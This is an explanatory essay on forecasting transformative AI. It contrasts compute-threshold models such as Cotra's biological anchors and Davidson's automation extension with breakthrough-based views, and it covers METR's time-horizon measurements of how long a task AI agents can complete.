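# Whether transformative AI arrives by a trend crossing a threshold or by a discrete breakthrough

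## Two accounts of how transformative AI would arrive

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People disagree about when it will arrive, partly because they disagree about what would bring it about. On the *trend account*, it arrives when a steadily growing quantity, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, passes a required level, the *threshold*. Someone who accepts this account can estimate the years remaining by tracking that quantity. On the *breakthrough account*, arrival depends on one or more conceptual discoveries that nobody has yet made and whose dates can't be predicted from any trend.

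### Transformative AI and AGI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which a system passes if it fits any one of three descriptions. It could do, unaided, all the work human scientists would need to do to develop a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or it could be a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

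The comparison with the industrial revolution is literal. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk, which is usually a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift after the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars.

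*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a related term for a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be less restrictive, since a system that only read scientific papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology enormously while lacking many human abilities. Definitions of AGI also vary, and Wu (2026) compares several in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"). OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind grades systems in five levels by performance and generality. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), adds that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were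 general but barely articulate.

This looseness affects forecasts. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man tied his statement to a definition, a test or a threshold. Two forecasters who give different years for "AGI" may therefore agree about which systems will be built and when, and disagree only about which one counts as AGI. Transformative AI has the advantage of being defined by its effects on the world, though those effects may appear only some time after the system exists.

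### Compute and algorithmic progress

*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Developers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations it performs each second. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one Nvidia H100, a chip that sold for roughly $30,000. That is about 3 × 10²² FLOP over a year of running. Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 would need about eighty years to do that, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

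*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes measuring it either by holding ability fixed and seeing how far the compute falls, or by holding compute fixed and seeing how far ability rises. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, though this compares two companies and doesn't measure one month's progress. Estimates of the yearly rate differ widely. The studies that *GATE* draws on find that the compute needed for a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months, or roughly a factor of two a year, whereas *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

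*Effective compute* combines the two by multiplication:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

If this year's methods need a quarter of the FLOP that last year's did, then 10²⁵ FLOP used this year is equivalent to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with last year's methods. This calculation assumes that algorithmic progress is independent of growth in compute, but some evidence suggests it is not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the improvements that helped equally at every scale added up to less than a tenfold gain, compared with an estimated total gain of roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Much of the remaining gain seems to appear only when developers also use more compute. If so, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

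### Arrival as the crossing of a threshold

With these terms the trend account fits in one line:

arrival = the first year *t* in which *C(t)* × *A(t)* ≥ *R*

Here *C(t)* is the compute available for the largest training run in year *t*, *A(t)* is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, and *R* is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative system with the base year's methods. The best-known forecast of this form is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which uses 2020 as the base year. Epoch AI explains in a summary of her framework that the left-hand side follows from three trends that one can extrapolate: better algorithms, cheaper computation, and developers' growing willingness to spend. *R* has no trend to extrapolate and is much harder to estimate. Cotra estimated it by comparison with the human brain and with evolution.

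Suppose *R*, the effective compute required, is a million times today's level and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The threshold is then six years away. Because growth is exponential, misjudging *R* by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only three years in either direction. The date also depends on the growth rate. If raw compute grows fourfold a year, closing the same million-fold gap takes about five and a half years with algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, and about two and a half years with 60 times a year.

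Instead of compute, other forecasters extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that AI can finish at a stated success rate. They look for the year in which it reaches some required length. The main proponents of the trend account are forecasters such as Cotra and the modellers at Epoch AI, along with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose much more sweeping version extends the steady improvement of computer chips to technology as a whole.

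### Arrival as the date of a discovery

The breakthrough account has a formula too, though a less useful one:

arrival = the latest of *D*₁, *D*₂, …, *D*ₙ

Each *D* is the date of one discovery that transformative AI requires. If it requires only one, it arrives on that date, plus whatever time the engineering takes. If it requires several, arrival depends on the last one, so adding a discovery to the list can delay arrival but can't hasten it. For example, if three independent discoveries each have an even chance of coming within ten years, the chance that all three come in that time is one in eight. A strict holder of the breakthrough account would decline to assign even those individual probabilities.

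The main proponents of the breakthrough account include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* attacks forecasts like Cotra's, and the philosopher Margaret Boden, who stressed the obstacles between existing systems and AGI and distrusted long-range prediction. Some AI researchers accept part of this view. Musser quotes Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field and finds that GPT-6 Astra does his work faster but lacks a creative spark, and Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models use.

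A person can accept both formulas and take whichever date is later. Epoch AI's summary gives an example in which the compute arrived after the ideas. Many of the methods that succeeded in the era of deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) were decades old, and performed competitively only once researchers had enough compute. Trend forecasters reasonably take encouragement from this, but it does not show that the ideas still needed have already been published.

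Trend forecasters also allow for discoveries, which raise *A(t)* in their formula, and they expect many discoveries of different sizes to average out into steady growth. The disagreement is over what kind of discovery is missing. If the missing idea would only reduce the compute needed for a known result, it belongs in *A(t)* and the formula can account for it. But if no amount of compute would produce transformative AI without the idea, then *R* is infinite for present methods and the curve never reaches it.

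### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for the breakthrough account often combine three claims: that transformative AI requires new concepts, that nobody can forecast when new concepts will come, and that AI capabilities will jump when they do. Each claim could be true without the other two.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, comes close to holding that AI needs new concepts whose arrival can be forecast. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he named continual learning, memory and reasoning in April 2026 as problems that researchers still had to solve, and by October he was dating AGI to 2028 or 2029. These statements don't commit him to a sudden jump. His date may not be reliable, since in December 2025 he still thought AGI might be five to ten years away.

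An engineer might accept that the dates of discoveries can't be forecast, and that nobody could have predicted the year of the last major change in neural-network design. She could still think this is irrelevant to when transformative AI arrives, because she believes the current design needs only more compute. She also expects ability to climb about as gradually as budgets do.

A third person might expect existing methods to produce a sudden jump once compute passes the threshold. On this view, the date of the crossing is fairly predictable, and AI systems do little of the economy's work until shortly before that date and nearly all of that work shortly after.

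The claim that transformative AI cannot be forecast also has a weak sense, that nobody can name the year, and a strong one, that nobody can give meaningful odds. Karnofsky saw no data or arguments that should give anyone confidence about dates. He attributed this to the long time spans, the vague concepts and the lack of detailed public analysis, not to a missing discovery. He still put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Much of the argument between the two sides is about whether such odds mean anything.

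### When it arrives and how fast things then change

When transformative AI arrives and how fast things change around that date are separate questions, and *GATE* has a parameter for each. The first is the effective compute at which AI can do essentially every task in the economy, which corresponds to *R*. The second, the "FLOP gap", is the number of powers of ten between that level and the lower level at which AI starts to automate tasks it doesn't already do. Between the two levels, the automated share of tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

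Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows tenfold a year and that full automation becomes possible in 2040. If the FLOP gap is two orders of magnitude, the climb to full automation starts in 2038, and people have two years to notice it. If the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the climb starts in 2032, and people have eight years to notice it, though the arrival date is the same.

Even a system able to do every task would not transform the economy overnight. In *GATE*, output also depends on how well one task can substitute for another, how readily workers move to the remaining tasks, and how quickly firms can build chips and data centres. Muehlhauser likewise notes that an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution need not have occurred by the forecast date of transformative AI. The breakthrough account does not settle the speed of change either. A discovery might work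 at full strength within weeks, or it might need ten years of refinement. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Wu cites, expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will be able to identify a change in the trend, even afterwards.

### The same record, read two ways

Both sides look at the same history of AI and earlier technologies, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) offers an explanation of why that history does not settle the matter. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mainly disagreements about the history of technological change, and only secondarily about the machines themselves. They divide the disputants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". This division does not match the one between trend and breakthrough, since a person can be certain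 that AGI would transform everything and still think its date unknowable.

Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about which curve fits the historical record. Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil fits an exponential, which keeps steepening. Modis fits an S-curve, which steepens until its midpoint and then flattens towards a ceiling. Early on, the two curves are almost identical. When the S-curve is at 1% of its ceiling, the exponential is about 1% higher. At 10% it is about 11% higher, and at the midpoint it is twice as high. Early data therefore cannot show which curve is right. Kurzweil replied to Modis that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

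Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks that successive technologies, each building on the last, form a cascade whose overall shape is exponential. Both the trend and breakthrough accounts fit this picture. A trend forecaster extends the overall exponential, while someone who holds the breakthrough account sees the newest S-curve begin to flatten and asks who has discovered the next one, which the overall exponential doesn't show.

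*Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares the chains of premises that optimists and pessimists about AI risk rely on, supports the general diagnosis that the two sides disagree more often about predictions and causal mechanisms than about facts. Fisher and Severini go further, arguing that the underlying questions, including whether technology will keep growing exponentially, cannot be scientifically proven. That seems too strong, and their own paper contains a counterexample. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of people online to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now near 92% and still rising. Modis had called his figure notional, but later data showed it was wrong. This took years of further observation, though, and a population share at least has a known maximum, unlike compute or the stock of discoveries.

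## Forecasting arrival from computing power

Forecasts based on computing power began with a comparison between computers and the brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

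People still disagree about when Moravec expected human-level AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) says Moravec predicted it for about 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on her report, called this uncharitable in the comments. He took the 2010 date to be about hardware, and thought the surrounding text pointed to large effects from AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that the book predicted human-equivalent power on a personal computer in 40 years and machines surpassing people in every important way within 50. The writer gwern added that Moravec treated hardware as a precondition, with research starting in earnest only once compute was cheap. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have revised his forecast between 1988 and 1998, after ten years had made the earlier one look worse. That doesn't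 answer Christiano and Kokotajlo, who were both discussing the 1988 book.

Moravec's forecast has done well on hardware. At the price and speed given earlier for Nvidia's H100 chip, $1,000 buys about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, already three times his figure if his operations are counted as FLOP. But his figure covers only the compute needed to run a mind, and today's methods use far more compute to train a system than to run it. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post explaining Cotra's report, mentions a Japanese supercomputer that performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a hundred times what Cotra thinks a brain does. That machine would need about three million years to perform the 10³¹ FLOP in her lowest neural-network estimate for training.

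### From running a brain to training one

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods. This amount is the *R* in the trend formula. Her central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, partly by reasoning that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, that each fires roughly once a second, and that each firing does about one FLOP. Cotra allowed a transformative model ten times the brain's figure, because human designs are often less efficient than their evolved counterparts.

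For four of her six estimates she then used a formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the compute the model uses for each second of experience at human speed, about 10¹⁶ FLOP. *H* is the *effective horizon length*, the number of seconds of experience in one training example. The remaining terms give the number of examples needed, which depends on *P*, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns), and on constants fitted to existing models, including α, which is about 0.8. For three of the four, the *neural-network anchors*, she divided *F* by about 30 to get *P*, since a typical network uses between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per second for each parameter. This gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

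If each example lasts 32 seconds, it takes 10¹⁶ × 32, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, FLOP. Her median for this case is 10³¹ FLOP, which implies about 3 × 10¹³ examples, or one for every ten parameters.

Cotra called the effective horizon, *H*, her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that has to learn how to master unfamiliar skills might need months of experience before anything shows whether it has succeeded. Training would probably mix the two, and the effective horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In Cotra's example, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She therefore split the calculation into short, medium and long horizons, and found that a horizon a thousand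 times longer raises the computation needed for training by somewhat more than a thousandfold.

### The other anchors and their weights

The *lifetime anchor* compares training with a human upbringing. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people. The text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, amounts to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program from Google's DeepMind, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

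The *genome anchor* uses the same formula with a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might do the same. She doubted this because the mouse genome is about as large as ours, so by the same reasoning a model that learns new video games as well as a person would cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had managed to build one.

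The *evolution anchor* counts all the computation done by animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm performing 10⁴ FLOP/s, with 10²¹ worms alive at any time, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | What sets the training cost | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a thousand human upbringings | 10²⁸ | 5% |
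| Neural network, short horizon | examples of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | a genome's worth of parameters | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none | none | 10% |

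The lifetime figure in the table is ten times the result of the calculation above, because Cotra adjusted all the estimates for the fact that transformative AI did not yet exist. Training AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. She reasoned that if a little more computation would have been enough, some company would have paid for it. She therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values from there up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and almost none of the others'.

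The last row of the model comes closest to the breakthrough account. It covers the possibility that 2020 methods would fail even with as much compute as evolution used, in which case Cotra assumed no transformative AI this century. She gave this possibility a 10% probability and thought 25% was defensible, but could not see a case for 50%. Her main evidence was that machine learning already did some things that evolution had selected for, such as recognising objects, with vastly less compute. AlphaStar's whole training run used less compute than animals' nervous systems performed in one second of evolutionary history. According to the evolution anchor, it should therefore have been only as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

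She also separated two kinds of algorithmic progress: steady improvement, which lowers a computing requirement that is already finite, and breakthroughs, which take a task from impossible, or needing an astronomical amount of computing power, to "broadly feasible". She had past data for the steady kind, though not much of it.

### From a threshold to a date

To turn *R* into a date, Cotra estimated how fast the price of compute would fall, spending on training would grow, and algorithms would improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. It also reports that she expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of a large country's GDP, with that GDP growing 3% a year. She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute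 required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and would reduce it by a total factor of between 100 and 100,000 by 2100.

Cotra's combined result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The total could never have gone much above 90% because of the last row of the table. The forecast varied widely across reasonable settings. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* tabulates her conservative, best-guess and aggressive versions, which give 2%, 18% and 45% by 2036, and 60%, 80% and 90% by 2100. The conservative version has a median of 2090. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives her 2020 results in rounder numbers, as about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

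A post on Astral Codex Ten tried to overturn the forecast by changing many assumptions at once. It dropped the genome anchor, quadrupled the weight of the lifetime anchor, cut maximum spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered GDP growth to 2%, and assumed that compute prices would fall more slowly and algorithms would improve faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes offset one another, and a tenfold cut in the spending limit removes just one order of magnitude from a total of more than ten.

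A simplified example with one threshold and one constant growth rate shows which errors matter. Suppose that in 2020 the threshold is 12 orders of magnitude above the largest training run, as 10³⁵ is above 10²³, and that effective compute multiplies by *g* each year. Then:

years to arrival = 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g*

If the yearly growth factor *g* is 3.6, arrival takes about 22 years; if it is 10.7, arrival takes about 12. Moving the threshold up or down by two orders of magnitude shifts the date by 3.6 years at the slower rate and 1.9 years at the faster one. Misjudging yearly growth by a factor of three therefore shifts the date by ten years, as much as misjudging the threshold by more than five orders of magnitude.

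### How the inputs fared

The two growth rates in the example come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which draws on John Crox's evaluation using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The slower rate is what Cotra expected, according to the post, and the faster one is what happened. Compute for the largest runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, but she left out the growing length of training runs and assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year.

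That 30% rested mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who had retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate in her forecast because, she reasoned, researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task that no system has yet performed. She also wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and that many readers would want to change her assumptions.

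The adjustment was in the wrong direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found the easiest improvements. Even without the adjustment, the estimate would have been too slow, since halving the compute needed every 16 months is a gain of only about 1.7 times a year. The faster rate may not last if growth in compute slows.

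The figure of 3.6 for Cotra's expected growth also looks too high for the long run. If prices halve every 2.5 years, spending doubles every two years and compute requirements halve every 2 to 3.5 years, combined growth is between 2.3 and 2.6 times a year. At 2.4 times a year, 12 orders of magnitude take about 32 years, which gives 2052, her actual median. The match is partly luck, since she assumed spending would grow faster before 2025 and slower after it reached its limit. Still, the lower rate means that she underestimated growth by more than the comparison of 3.6 with 10.7 suggests. Changing only the algorithmic rate in this simple version, from 1.3 to 3 times a year, moves the date from 2052 to about 2036, so most of the error does come from that rate.

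The threshold is much harder to check. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the neural-network anchor with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The blog also argues that the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. That inference is weak because Cotra's horizon is the length of experience in a training example, while the blog uses the length of tasks a finished system can complete. She also explicitly allowed that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to long tasks.

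### Adding research automation

Tom Davidson published the best-known extension of the model in 2023, in a report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI would go from partial to full automation. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020 and asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Between those two points, as in *GATE*, the automated share of tasks rises with effective compute.

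Cotra's model treats growth in compute and algorithms as an outside input. In Davidson's, some of the automated tasks are research on chips and software, so AI that can do part of this work makes effective compute grow faster, which lets AI do more of the work. He simulated this with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research drives progress but each improvement takes more research than the last. The feedback therefore has to outpace this growing difficulty. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

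In 2025 Crox re-ran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures and got full automation of the economy around 2030, with scenarios ranging from 2026 on aggressive assumptions to 2035 on conservative ones. The aggressive date has almost passed without any such automation. Crox changed two of the model's inputs. He raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. He also cut the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³², because he judged that existing systems could already do between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research. Astral Codex Ten presents 2030 as the model's result with the right growth rates, which leaves out the second change.

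Only the growth rate is measured; the lower threshold is inferred from a rough judgement about what today's systems can do. In the simplified arithmetic, a threshold four orders of magnitude lower is reached nearly four years sooner at growth of 12 times a year, and ten years sooner at 2.5 times. Some of the gap between 2043 and 2030 therefore comes from a changed opinion about *R*. Kokotajlo recalls that when he went through Cotra's spreadsheet years earlier and set each parameter to what he thought right, he also got a median of around 2030. The same model can produce either date, so it does little to settle a dispute between people who disagree about the parameters.

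### Criticisms of the method

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mostly restates the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips, will continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for decades, almost any finite threshold will eventually be reached, even one as large as evolution's. In his figures for 2100, algorithmic progress alone gave a 34% chance of transformative AI, about three orders of magnitude of extra compute raised it to 52%, and another four raised it to 78%. That is close to what one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude, in which each extra order adds around five or six percentage points.

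Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background conditions, and that the model was still useful for calculating a date given this one. Later events have supported that reply, since companies have bought more compute mostly by spending more money, without waiting for it to get much cheaper. But Nostalgebraist was still right about the broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. He briefly mentioned the estimate of algorithmic progress as another example, and it turned out to be the number that mattered most.

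Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used a broad distribution for the compute requirement but single fixed values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. He thought this made the model overconfident. He also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data. The simplified example supports his objection to fixed rates, because a growth rate anywhere between 3.6 and 10.7 leaves the date uncertain by ten years even when the threshold is known exactly. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as forecasters now typically expect, and a range of growth rates would have raised that figure.

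*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) makes the opposite complaint, that the model is too uncertain to be informative. It praises the report but points out that a compute requirement spread over more than 20 orders of magnitude shouldn't narrow anyone's view by much. Both complaints can be right, because the distribution is very wide in FLOP, but the model converts FLOP into years with a fixed exponential, which makes the answer look more precise than the evidence justifies.

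### Whether the date is an upper bound

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky defended the report while agreeing with critics about most of its specific weaknesses. He argued that the model estimates the cost of one very expensive, brute-force way of making transformative AI, training an enormous neural network on an enormous amount of data. Once somebody can afford that, somebody will probably have done it or found a cheaper way. A new discovery could make the date earlier, but a lack of discoveries would not delay it. The forecast is therefore a soft upper bound on the arrival date and does not require predicting which method will succeed.

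Forecasting from computing power is the trend account's best answer to the objection that discoveries can't be forecast, since it is meant to make the dates of discoveries irrelevant. It depends on brute force working at some scale. Yudkowsky expected a scaled-up GPT-3 to level off not far beyond GPT-3's own ability. Astral Codex Ten reports that as of 2026 more compute had mostly kept improving AI at the predicted rate, and that no new paradigm had appeared. This counts against an early plateau. It isn't a clean test of brute force, though, because developers did more than scale up the 2020 design. In 2024 they began having models use much more compute while answering, and the length of tasks AI could finish started to grow faster.

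The assumed exchange rate between compute and ideas, on which *R* depends, holds only over a limited range, as computer chess illustrates. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 event with about 50 times less compute, and modern hardware would have made Fritz more than a thousand times cheaper to run. On this measure hardware mattered more than ideas. But ideas matter far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because adding compute to Fritz would hardly get it there.

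Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that forecasts from compute might work anyway because each method has a range in which more compute helps, beyond which the gains shrink, and new methods mainly extend that range. On this view, ability keeps rising with compute as long as somebody finds the next method in time. Proponents of the breakthrough account dispute that condition. If the next method comes late, adding compute to the old one brings little further progress, and the upper bound fails.

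The bound also assumes that the trends in spending and prices continue. Cotra described the model as estimating when the necessary compute would be affordable if business went on as usual. She thought it would overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because data, testing or regulation might cause delays even when the compute was available. She thought it would underestimate the chance for dates such as 2075, since researchers would probably have found another route by then. On balance she treated its median as a central estimate, whereas Karnofsky's argument would make it a late one.

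Karnofsky's numbers fit poorly with his defence. The model gave a median of about 2052, but he expected transformative AI around 2060, because he thought that claims this large carry a burden of proof and moved his estimate later to allow for it. That is reasonable for a central estimate, but someone who believed that 2052 was the late end of the plausible range would have moved it earlier. He also granted that the report contained nothing to change the mind of anyone with independent reasons to expect transformative AI soon. The bounding reading holds up on that point, and it would have been a mistake to cite the low probability that Cotra gave to the early 2030s as evidence that arrival by then was unlikely.

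## Forecasting arrival from the length of tasks AI can finish

A forecast from compute needs a threshold that nobody can measure until a transformative system exists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead tracks what existing systems can do. Its measure, the time horizon, is based on the length of tasks they can complete, and forecasters extend its trend much as Cotra extended trends in compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length because AI agents, models that carry out work step by step using software tools, seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step.

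### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. One of the longer ones took eight hours and involved rewriting a program that tests financial trades so that it ran 30 times faster.

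They then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on the tasks, recording over 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

Next, each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each run as a success or a failure. The researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

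chance of success = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here *t* is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. Each agent has its own fitted *h* and β. When a task has length *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the agent succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

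Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or about every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025.

Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of this line more than any single point on it. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If the sample contains unusually hard tasks, every model's measured horizon will be too short by a similar factor, and the doubling time will hardly change.

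### Succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably

The researchers also calculated the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. It doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, but was four to six times shorter. If the gap is fivefold, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 8 hours. If the fitted curve holds at higher success rates, its 90% horizon is about 3 hours and its 99% horizon about 12 minutes. These last two figures depend on the shape of the curve, because Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure success rates as high as 95% with confidence. The gap also varies between models. It was almost elevenfold for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

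The philosopher Toby Ord suggests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent may have a constant chance of going wrong in each minute's worth of human work, so that its success rate falls exponentially with task length. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would then be a little under a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The measured gap is wider, so the explanation is at best approximate.

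If Ord is roughly right, his explanation favours the trend account, because long tasks would need no ability that short ones don't, and agents could reach any length by making fewer mistakes. But Ord also pointed out that a program could score every task in METR's set. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks, so the results may not carry over to work without a clear test of success.

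### From seven months to under four

There were already signs of faster growth in 2025. The model o3 was well above the long-run trend, and a fit to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new set and 165 on the old one. Most of this drop came from the change of tasks and random variation between runs.

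The length of tasks that models could finish had also begun to grow faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of developers' spending on compute.

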